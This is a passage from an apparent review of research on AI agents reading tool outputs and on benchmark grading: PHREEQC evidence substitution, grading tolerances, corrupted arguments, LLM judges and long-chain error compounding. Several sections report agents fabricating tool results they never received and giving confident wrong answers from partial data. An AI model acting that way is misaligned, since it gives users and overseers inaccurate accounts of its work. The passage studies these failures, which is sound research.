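One question asks for the pH of pure water after the addition of a little sulfuric acid. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745, and PHREEQC's report prints 2.751. The agent can also ask PHREEQC to write chosen quantities to a second file, which shows more digits. With the report in a file, GPT-5.1 took four steps:

1. It wrote the input file and asked for a second file containing the pH.
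2. It ran the simulation. The harness returned a table of contents that pointed to the section of the report with the pH.
3. It opened its own file instead, which gave the pH as 2.75065.
4. It answered 2.750.

The agent cut 2.75065 to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751. The researchers' program counts a longer number as the right value if it rounds to the right option, so the build and exposure stages succeeded, but closure failed.

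Zhang and colleagues call this behavior evidence substitution, because the agent does not open the program's main report and relies instead on a file it designed itself. They also counted cases where the value an agent saw would give the right option if rounded and a wrong one if truncated. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 such cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only one of 35.

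*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* attributed the weaker models' losses to difficulty navigating the report. The trajectories give little support for that explanation, since the agents often did not open the report at all. The researchers read 30 of the losses by hand and found only one in which the agent had gone to the wrong section.

### The same simulation with two kinds of delivery

Comparing complete runs can't fully isolate the effect of delivery, because an agent may write a different simulation each time. The tool descriptions also differed, and the one used with the report in context discouraged further reading. To remove both differences, Zhang and colleagues stopped each of GPT-5.2's runs on 131 numerical questions at its first successful simulation, then continued it from there three times with each kind of delivery. The agent had the same instructions in both versions and could not run the simulator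 again.

Changing only how the report was delivered affected GPT-5.2's answers. The model answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report in context and in 243 of 393 with the report in a file, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). On the 84 questions for which the simulation had certainly printed the right value, accuracy was 93.7% with the report in context and 83.7% with it in a file.

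Averaged over all their runs, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored within one point of their accuracy with the report in context. GPT-5.1 lost 11.3 points and GPT-5.2 lost 7.9, although the GPT-5.2 result is not statistically significant after correction for testing five models. GPT-5.4's score stayed stable despite a good deal of evidence substitution. Its closure fell by 10 points, but its simulations computed the right value more often, which largely offset the drop.

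Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers analyzed separately, failed differently. Its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 27.8%, mainly because on 80 of the 158 questions it used up its 24 steps without answering.

### Naming the file or explaining how to round

If the agents were merely bad at rounding, an instruction to round correctly should help. If the trouble lay in their choice of file, it should help to tell them which file to use. Zhang and colleagues tested both instructions with the report in a file:

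| Model | Instruction | Report never opened | Chose the cut-off value | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 57.0% | 11 of 15 | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Round correctly | 55.1% | 17 of 25 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Answer from the report | 0.0% | no cases | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 48.7% | 3 of 5 | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Round correctly | 45.9% | 14 of 19 | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Answer from the report | 1.6% | no cases | 99.2% |

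Naming the report as authoritative raised GPT-5.2's overall accuracy from 63.3% to 66.8%, about its level with the report in context. GPT-5.1 rose from 53.8% to 61.7% but stayed about five points below that level. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6%, about eight points above its average with either delivery method. The rounding instruction did not consistently help.

But as well as naming a file, the successful instruction warned that the other files contain "unrounded values that can match a neighboring option", which describes the trap. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction, so they cannot tell the effect of the warning from that of the file name. A test with no added instruction gives better evidence that the choice of file matters. When the harness pasted in every report that fit within 100,000 characters and used a table of contents only for longer ones, closure rose to 94.9%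 for GPT-5.2 and 98.5% for GPT-5.1.

### How far this is a failure of retrieval

An agent that reads 2.75065 has retrieved the right value, and in more detail than the question requires. It fails only because one of the options is 2.750. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the scores with cut-off answers counted as correct:

| Model | Change with the report in a file, as graded | Change with cut-off answers accepted |
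|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −3.2 points | +0.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −8.4 points | −2.8 points |
| GPT-5.1 | −10.8 points | −8.5 points |

Most of GPT-5.2's loss therefore comes from options that differ by one digit. GPT-5.1 has a more serious problem. In 17 trajectories it computed the right value but never saw it, and in 14 of them it had skipped the report. Usually its own file contained a different quantity, such as the logarithm of the one in the question. A more forgiving grader would not fix this retrieval failure. But part of GPT-5.1's measured loss comes from guessing less, which many users would prefer. It chose no option in 6.1% of runs with the report in a file, compared with 1.9% with the report in context, and in most of these cases its simulation had never produced the right value.

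A fill-in version of the questions has no options. GPT-5.4 answered 145 of these with the report in a file. It skipped the report on 97 and used its own file every time, so near-identical options can't have caused this. For most answers, the grader allows an error of just under half a unit in the last printed digit. On the pH question, 2.75065 would pass because it differs from 2.751 by 0.00035, which is less than 0.0005.

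GPT-5.4 was right on 55 of the 97 questions where it skipped the report (57%) and on 31 of the other 48 (65%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't run the fill-in version with the report in context, so they can't say whether delivering the report as a file lowers accuracy when there are no answer options. The agents tend to ignore the main report in both versions of the test, but how much this lowers accuracy depends heavily on how the test checks answers. All of these GPT agents ran without a set level of reasoning effort, and more explicit reasoning might change the result.

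### How close a number must be

For a reported value *x*, a true value *x*\* and a tolerance *ε*, graders commonly use one of two rules:

- absolute tolerance: |*x* − *x*\*| ≤ *ε*
- relative tolerance: |*x* − *x*\*| / |*x*\*| ≤ *ε*

*scBench* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing gene activity in single cells, supports both rules. The task's author chooses one rule for each field, and the agent passes only if every field passes.

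How strictly answers are scored can change how far apart two agents appear. *WirelessBench* (2026), which covers wireless networks, scored the same answers with a tolerance and with a strict limit of 0.1% relative error. Under the strict limit, GPT-4o's score fell from 68.0% to 51.8%, while the score of an agent that checked its answers with tools fell from 84.6% to 79.1%. The gap grew from 17 points to 27.

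No single relative tolerance suits every value. The strict grader in *Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of a data-analysis agent, allows a 2% difference. That would accept all four options on the pH question, and even a 0.1% limit would accept 2.750. Either limit would also accept order 9048 in place of 9052 in the shop example, because the numbers differ by only 0.04%, even though they identify different orders.

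*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, avoids this by setting a margin for each question and requiring an exact match for identifiers and small counts. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), another data-analysis benchmark, ignores trailing zeros but marks 0.12 wrong when the answer is 0.125, unless the task states a tolerance.

The grader must also identify which number in the agent's output is its answer. *Grading the Grader* reports that taking the last number often marks right answers wrong, because that number may be a step counter. The study's grader instead collects several candidate numbers and checks the one closest to the correct value. This can credit an agent for a number that it mentioned but did not give as its answer. Asking the agent to report each value in a named field would avoid both errors.

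### Reading long tool outputs

Putting results in files can also hurt agents on questions that don't depend on the last digit. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 116 questions about long conversation histories. With plain text search, GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness answered 93.1% correctly when the search results came back directly and 55.2% when the harness wrote them to a file. An LLM judge compared the answers with reference answers, so cut-off decimals probably didn't cause the drop. Without an analysis like the one for PHREEQC, it is unclear whether the agent failed to open the file or misread it.

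If a harness shortens a long output instead, the agent may never see the rest. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) found no case of an agent requesting the next part of a shortened response in logs from software that connects coding agents to outside services. Two other sets of logs did contain such requests. In a separate test, they asked five models to pick the relevant file from a list. Putting the right file first in about 70% of lists instead of 50% changed accuracy by less than three points. For these fairly short lists, whether the right file was included mattered much more than where it appeared.

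*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model reads evidence that is already in its context. It uses a guessing game about identifying a hidden Pokémon. A program plays the game, calling a search tool, making guesses and receiving feedback on each one. The model under test gets the finished record, which is 32,000 to 4 million tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and answers a question about it. For example, the model might have to say whether a name appears in the tool results of two particular rounds, or count how often an attribute appears in the feedback. There are eight types of question. A second version of the benchmark replaces all names and attributes with codes so that knowledge of Pokémon doesn't help.

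The search tool has two formats. The concise one returns only the candidates that meet all the search conditions, so a record of a given length contains many short rounds. The verbose one returns a full list for each condition, which makes for fewer but much longer results. For each question, Fang and colleagues also calculated how many tokens a model must go through to find and assemble the evidence. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with records of 128,000 tokens:

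| Tool format | Evidence is in | Tokens needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Verbose | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

All four records are equally long, but accuracy falls steadily as the amount of text needed to answer the questions rises. This suggests total length is a poor guide to difficulty. However, the questions about tool results require different operations from those about feedback, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

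Because the record always contains the evidence, these accuracies resemble closure rates, though they include some lucky answers. They are far below the 94 to 99% that the GPT models achieved with PHREEQC's report in context. A PHREEQC question usually needs one labelled number, while AgentLongBench often requires comparing or counting items across long lists. GPT-4.1 is also an older model.

### Extracting values from structured responses

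Many tools return their results as JSON, a text format that nests labelled values inside one another. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, wrote 1,298 questions about real JSON responses from services such as hotel booking and company filings. A Python program computed each true answer from the response, much as an oracle script would. The 15 models received the complete response and either answered directly or wrote code to find the answer. Three of them, all now old, show the main pattern in exact-match accuracy:

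| Model | Method | Extract one value | Filter records | Combine records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct answer | 94.8% | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Code | 65.3% | 50.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 91.4% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | Code | 72.6% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Direct answer | 30.9% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Code | 78.3% | 60.4% | 88.6% |

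Strong models could usually copy a single value but had much more trouble selecting all the records that met a condition. Code helped with filtering and combining, which involve many small comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 0.0% probably reflects the format of its answers more than its reading, because exact-match scoring rejects a right answer surrounded by extra text.

Some errors resembled the shop agent's mistake of reporting the total of the wrong order. A model was asked for the area of one type of hotel room and gave the area of another. A model asked for the arrival airport of the first flight on a journey from Munich to Stockholm via Helsinki answered Stockholm instead of Helsinki. In both cases, the response the model was given contained the right value.

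To test whether the size and structure of the responses caused such errors, Kate and colleagues used their answer-finding code to cut each response to its relevant parts, which made it about 12 times shorter on average. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. Real agents can't do this, since it requires knowing which parts hold the answer, but the increase shows how much accuracy the models lost because of the surrounding material. In a related study, *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) lengthened tool responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large.

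Newer models still make many errors when filling in a set of fields. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), 21 models produced almost entirely valid JSON, but their share of correct values was 15 to 25 percentage points lower than their share of valid outputs. GPT-5.4 got 79.8% of the values right, only slightly more than GPT-4.1's 78.3%. A benchmark that asks agents to report several values in JSON therefore has to check each value, because valid JSON is almost no evidence that the values are right.

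## Simulated tools replayed: the effect of one wrong argument

An agent can read a tool's output correctly and still be wrong if the call had the wrong argument. For example, if an agent needs the weather in London but the tool receives "Manchester", the result is a valid report about the wrong city. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measures how often such an error leads to a failed task. The current version withdraws several results from earlier versions, which were titled *Auditing Automated Evaluation, Error Propagation, and Runtime Mitigation in Tool-Using Language Agents*.

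The benchmark has 2,000 tasks, nearly all about calendars, weather or medical records, and another 300 about retail. Easy tasks take one tool call, medium ones a chain of two, and hard ones a chain of three or a branch. Each subject has three to five simulated tools, Python functions that always return the same result for the same arguments. A program can therefore make the correct calls at any time and get the results that the agent should have received.

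A grading program called the validator uses these results to make four checks:

| Check | What must be right | In the weather example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The run executed the tools that the task needs | The weather tool ran |
| Parameters | The tools received the right arguments | It ran for London |
| State | The simulated data ended up as it should | No change expected |
| Answer | The reported values agree with the correct results | The temperature is London's |

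The second check looks at the arguments that the tool executed, which in this experiment can differ from the ones the agent wrote.

### The paired experiment

Each pair is two runs of the same task by the same model, one of them clean. In the other, a program replaces an argument in the first call with a wrong but valid value just before the tool runs. The tools check only the format of their arguments, so they accept a wrong value such as "Manchester".

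Over 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the runs with one wrong argument, a difference of 22 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). The agents solved the task in 516 of the clean runs, but failed it in 286 of the matching altered runs. In 47 pairs, only the clean run failed. Some changes in both directions must be due to chance, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini got different verdicts about 15% of the time.

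The average combines very different groups. The figures for the third group follow from the published counts:

| Pairs | Number | Errors, clean run | Errors, altered run | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered run executed cleanly | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 |
| No tool executed in either run | 351 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All others | 358 | 33% | 53% | 20 |
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 |

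In nearly a third of the pairs there was no call to corrupt, and the validator failed both runs for not using the tools.

Gurram calls the 44.7-point rise descriptive, not causal. A pair belongs to that group only if the altered run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed the format check, and both conditions depend on what happened after the argument changed. Suppose one agent notices that the report is for Manchester, tries again and makes a formatting mistake. Its pair drops out of the group, while the pair of an agent that accepted the report stays in. This selection could exaggerate the effect. The group also contains more runs by models that write well-formed calls, and those models do better on clean runs too. The comparison over all 1,085 pairs avoids the problem because it keeps every pair, whatever the agent did.

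In 157 of the 286 new failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. In 135 of these, its answer also contained values that the correct results did not support. The other 22 runs passed the check on reported values but failed the parameter check, which the experiment causes to fail unless the agent calls the tool again with the right argument. Counting those 22 runs as correct would reduce the overall rise to about 20 points, so requiring a repeated call explains little of the effect. Most of the remaining new failures were unfinished runs (48), refusals (39) and made-up results (27).

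### Could the agents have noticed?

The agent had usually made the right request, so only the tool's result could reveal the mistake. An earlier test, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), instead added a faulty step to the agent's own record, where the agent could read it, and measured whether the agent corrected the error.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing an agent ignored a warning requires proof that contradicting evidence appeared before the agent first used the false value. It inserts false information into tool results in τ-bench and tests 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. In one test, the tool falsely confirmed that it had changed a flight reservation. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs, but they had already seen the unchanged reservation in only 17 of those 101.

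In another of their tests, the tool gave a return date earlier than the outbound flight in the same reservation, and the agents accepted it in all 149 runs. Newer models therefore still miss some contradictions even when the error and the evidence against it arrive together.

Errors that look like ordinary data seem to be the most dangerous. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents faulty tools in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned plausible but incomplete data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The actual total was $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, most agents reported that they could not get the data, and only 15.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer.

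### References that describe the task

LLM judges detected very little of the effect that the validator found. Gurram had three of them (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) decide by majority vote, and also tested GPT-4o-mini alone and a simple text-matching rule. All graded the same 1,085 pairs:

| Grader | Errors, clean run | Errors, altered run | Change in points | Change where the altered run executed cleanly |
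|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Three judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The estimated harm from the wrong argument, based on the three judges' verdicts, was 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 5.6. The interval includes zero, so the argument might have done no harm if we go by these verdicts alone. It seemed to help when answers were scored by text matching.

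The judges compared each answer with a stored reference that described the task but did not contain the answer. For example, the reference for the London question might describe the task as reporting the current temperature in London. An answer that gives Manchester's temperature as London's would fit this description, and the judge would have no number to check it against. The judges had also marked about two-thirds of the clean runs as wrong, so relatively few runs could go from right to wrong.

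The three human annotators, who labelled 100 runs, had the same references. They could judge whether an answer suited the task, but not whether its values were right. High agreement between a judge and these annotators would therefore be weak evidence about retrieval. The agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt, with kappa ranging from 0.21 to 0.72 over 17 combinations of judge and prompt.

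Judges do much better when they can see what the tools returned. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted 416 errors into correct runs by agents working with simulated patient records. Six judges graded each faulty run and its correct original. Each judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores 0.

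Judges that saw only the final answer scored about 0 on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Judges that saw the agent's calls, the tools' responses and the agent's reasoning scored 0.75 over all errors. Adding the tools' responses to the calls raised the score by 0.39. But misreported values, the errors that matter most for retrieval, were still the hardest to detect, with a score of 0.45.

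A judge tested only on faulty runs can seem to detect errors that its input doesn't show. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested four types of fault that do not change the agent's reply to the customer. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs equally often. When the same model received the full trajectory and an instruction to check every step, it flagged all of the faults and none of 100 clean runs.

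### One model, 63.4% or 5.6%

The choice of grader also changes which models look best. Gurram's text-matching rule accepts an answer if it contains any word of more than three letters from the reference, so "London" can be enough. These are the results on clean runs, along with the rise in errors that the validator found after the argument changed:

| Model | Correct: validator | Correct: text matching | Correct: three judges | Rise in errors, points |
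|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% | 33.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% | 0.6 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 63.4% by text matching and 5.6% under the validator on the same 306 runs. It executed no tool in 94% of them. Its answers still mentioned the city or calendar event from the request, which also appeared in the reference. The two methods' rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.14.

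Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so a wrong argument could rarely affect it. GPT-4o-mini executed no call in 95 of its 175, and in 79 it wrote at least one call that failed the format check. The last column alone would make these two models look the most robust, so a test of robustness to wrong arguments also has to report how often the agent executed a tool call.

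Switching to a better grader also reversed a favorable result for a safeguard. Gurram had built a monitor that withholds an answer after repeated tool errors, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. Graded by text matching, the monitor cut GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. Most of that reduction came from withholding a third of all answers, since withholding the same number at random would have cut wrong answers to 37.1%. Graded by the validator, the monitor did worse than chance, because the matching run without a monitor was wrong on only 100 of the 186 tasks where the monitor withheld an answer, and a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The monitor also can't catch the London error, because a call for Manchester executes normally and the number in the answer came from a tool.

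### Answers with no executed call

Some agents reported results that no tool had returned. Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its answer claimed a result or action that depended on a tool. In the altered runs of 13 models, the fabrication rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are probably underestimates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases an LLM judge flagged. By the judge's count, the rate for Gemini was 65.5%.

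The harness contributed a great deal to this. The agents wrote their calls as ordinary text, and a parser searched that text for an action to execute or a final answer. If both appeared in the same output, the parser took the final answer and ended the run without executing the action. Nothing made the model stop writing after the action. Across the nine proprietary models, 469 runs executed no tool call, and 462 of them ended this way. The model wrote a call for London's weather, immediately wrote the weather it expected, and the harness accepted that as the answer.

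The same model can behave quite differently with a different interface. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A harness could also stop the model after each action, or reject a final answer that follows an action that was never executed. The model did invent the weather, but how often this happens depends on both the model and the harness.

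The simulated tools were probably not the cause. In a pilot with four OpenAI models and 80 other tasks, agents gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

Benchmarks use different names for these failures. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), "Tool-Skip" means that the run had no valid executed call, and "Output-Fabrication" means that the agent called the tool and then added invented information. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a related case, in which the call succeeds but returns nothing usable. Gemini 2.5 Flash was forced to make such calls, and 14.1% of its responses either gave a value the tool had not supplied or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but had blacked out the value.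 Instructing the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

### Reference calls that contradict the question

Each task had a description and stored reference calls with their arguments. Gurram compared the stored calls with the user's request in the 945 tasks that the validator can check, and in 360 of them (38%) the calls contradicted the request. A grader that required the stored calls would mark an agent wrong on all 360 for doing exactly what the user asked, so a perfect agent could score at most 62% on these tasks.

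The earlier versions had described the references as manually verified. When requests follow known templates, a program can quickly check the references against them, and this check would have exposed the problem before any model ran. Audits of other benchmarks, described later, have also found faulty answer keys.

### The withdrawn measurements

The first versions reported that a wrong argument led to a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.62, and that a model's ability to reject bad inputs was unrelated to its ability to recover from them. Both claims depended on a stage score that was supposed to identify runs in which the wrong argument had affected execution. Gurram reread the scoring code and found that this score depended partly on whether text matching had marked the final answer wrong. The analysis had therefore selected runs partly because they failed, then measured how many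 had failed. Many of these runs had failed because of the agent's own malformed calls, and the substituted value had mostly never reached a tool. The apparent rejection rate mainly reflected how often a model called no tool.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, describe another measurement whose result is fixed in advance. They scored each step of a chain against a fixed sequence of correct values. After an agent's first mistake, none of 580 further steps returned to the correct sequence. Returning was not realistically possible, because the correct values depended on numbers hidden inside the tools, which the agent could no longer obtain. In the shop example, an agent that wrongly picks order 9048 and then correctly fetches its record would get no credit for the second step. Noorain and colleagues propose also scoring whether each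 step is right given the value the agent has.

### Limits of the experiment

Gurram, the study's only author, developed the validator while looking at some of the data it later graded, and that data could have shaped the rules. The seven models in the paired experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and o3-mini contributed only 35 pairs. The wrong argument was always in the first call of a short chain, so the results do not show how errors accumulate over many steps. Tests with controlled chain lengths measure this directly.

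The harness probably affects the numbers most. It never showed the agents which arguments each tool expected, so many calls failed for that reason alone. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. In a better harness, more calls would execute, and more wrong arguments would reach a tool. The average effect would be larger than 22 points unless the agents also became better at noticing wrong arguments.

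## FuncBenchGen, ToolMATH and E-Bench: accuracy as chains lengthen

Gurram put one wrong argument into the first call of a short chain. An agent making 50 calls has 50 chances to make a mistake like that without any tampering, so even a fairly reliable agent can fail many long tasks.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the result. A chain of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ. Setting *q*ⁿ equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

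- *n* = ln(1/2) / ln(*q*)

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about 693 steps |

Raising per-step success from 99% to 99.9% would barely show in a test of single calls, but it makes the chains an agent can complete ten times longer. Completing a chain half the time is also a low standard. To succeed nine times out of ten, an agent with 99% success per step can only take on chains of about 10 steps.

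Some real agents do better than this model predicts because they notice their mistakes. If an agent repairs half of its errors before using the results, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the chain length at which it succeeds half the time doubles to about 138 steps. Others do worse because they repeat a mistake once it is in their history, so their success rate per step falls as the run goes on. Errors also cluster in the harder tasks. An agent that never fails a step on half of its tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps on the rest still averages 99%. Over 200 steps it would complete 51% of its tasks, compared with 13% for an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps on every task.

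### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

An agent can fail a long task by choosing the wrong steps or by carrying out the right ones badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests only how well models carry out the steps. Models receive a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model is thus given both the plan, in the named word, and the knowledge it needs, in the dictionary. The test has no tools, but looking up a number and using it resembles making a call and using its result.

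All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy per turn was falling, either because the conversation had become longer or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two explanations by rewriting the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. They made more new mistakes when the history contained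 more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Reasoning also let models handle far more words in a single turn. Even the large models failed beyond six without it, but GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate, that would be about one mistake in 9,750 additions. These steps are not dependent hops, because numbers can be added in any order. The researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where order matters, and again found that models could do very little without written reasoning.

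They also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it, but deciding which step of a real task was wrong took a lot of judgment.

### FuncBenchGen: calls and hops varied separately

In most real tasks the agent has to work out the plan as well. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, 2025) built FuncBenchGen to test this with puzzles that a program generates on the spot, so no model can have seen the answers. Each puzzle gives the agent some starting values, a target to compute and a list of functions with random names such as func_yep. Every input and output has a type and subtype, and the agent has to infer from these which function's result another function needs.

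A function returns the right three-digit number only if it receives exactly the right inputs. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number with no error message. A correct final value is strong evidence that the agent followed the chain, because a guess would be right about once in a thousand attempts.

The last column below shows the score the compounding model predicts for 20 functions. It is the score on 5 functions raised to the fourth power, because the chain has four times as many steps.

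| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions | Predicted for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 0.07% |

GPT-5 did worse than predicted, but GPT-5-mini solved about 60 times as many of the longest puzzles as predicted, probably because each score averages over easy and hard puzzles. Some puzzles have few dependent hops and no irrelevant functions, and a weak model may be able to solve these almost regardless of puzzle size.

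FuncBenchGen can also hold the number of required calls constant and change how they depend on one another. With ten functions and a depth of one, nine calls can run in any order and the tenth uses their results. GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of these puzzles but fewer than 30% of those with depths of four to eight, which also required ten calls. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of difficulty on its own. GPT-5's success rate rose slightly when the functions formed almost a straight line. The Amazing Agent Race left open whether branching itself adds difficulty, and this result suggests that it adds some.

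Maekawa and colleagues also added up to 40 irrelevant functions. The ones that lowered accuracy could accept a required function's output, so they looked like plausible next steps. GPT-5 did better with unrelated extra functions than with none.

In about 80% of GPT-5's faulty calls, the agent used a value it had not yet obtained. In the rest, it had obtained the value but passed a wrong one. It never invented a function or supplied the wrong number of inputs. One early mistake can cause several faulty calls and so count several times in these percentages. The functions return wrong numbers without an error, which makes recovery harder than with many real services, which would report, for example, that order 9025 does not exist.

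### ToolMATH: long chains that models can skip

GPT-5 solved 15% of FuncBenchGen's longest puzzles and 99.2% of the problems in ToolMATH. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the steps of worked solutions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, into 12,369 Python tools. Each of its 7,699 problems is labeled with the number of dependent hops in its solution. Agents receive the tools they need, those tools mixed with distractors, or only distractors.

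The newest models hardly needed the tools:

| Model | Accuracy with the needed tools | Problems with at least one tool call | Accuracy with only distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 3.9% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 5.4% | 98.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 65.6% | 97.8% |

ToolMATH's problems have been public since 2021, and a model that can do the mathematics itself has no reason to call a tool. For such models, ToolMATH gives almost no evidence about retrieval over long chains. FuncBenchGen does provide this evidence, because its functions return random numbers that a model can't work out without calling them.

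Accuracy does fall with the number of hops for older models. These are GPT-4o-mini's results, in percent:

| Hops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 80 | 88 | 83 | 86 | 68 | 45 | 40 | 14 |
| With only the needed tools | 100 | 88 | 82 | 83 | 72 | 60 | 33 | 43 |

But accuracy falls just as clearly without tools, so problems with more hops are also harder mathematically. A drop in accuracy on them therefore does not show that the agent lost track of its tool calls. The group with the most hops probably contains only seven problems, since all of its published scores are multiples of one-seventh.

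Choi and colleagues report that distractors resembling the needed tools do the most harm on long chains, but GPT-4o-mini's results provide little support for this. Averaged over the number of distractors, its accuracy on chains of two to six hops was less than 4 points lower with the most similar distractors than with the least similar ones. At seven hops, its accuracy was higher with the most similar distractors. The gap for the longest chains was 14 points, but this amounts to one problem out of seven.

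They also plot accuracy against the number of calls each agent made. This curve can fall even if longer chains don't themselves reduce accuracy, because an agent that is struggling with a task often makes extra calls. Plotting accuracy against the number of hops in the reference solution avoids this problem, because the agent can't affect that number.

### New errors and inherited ones

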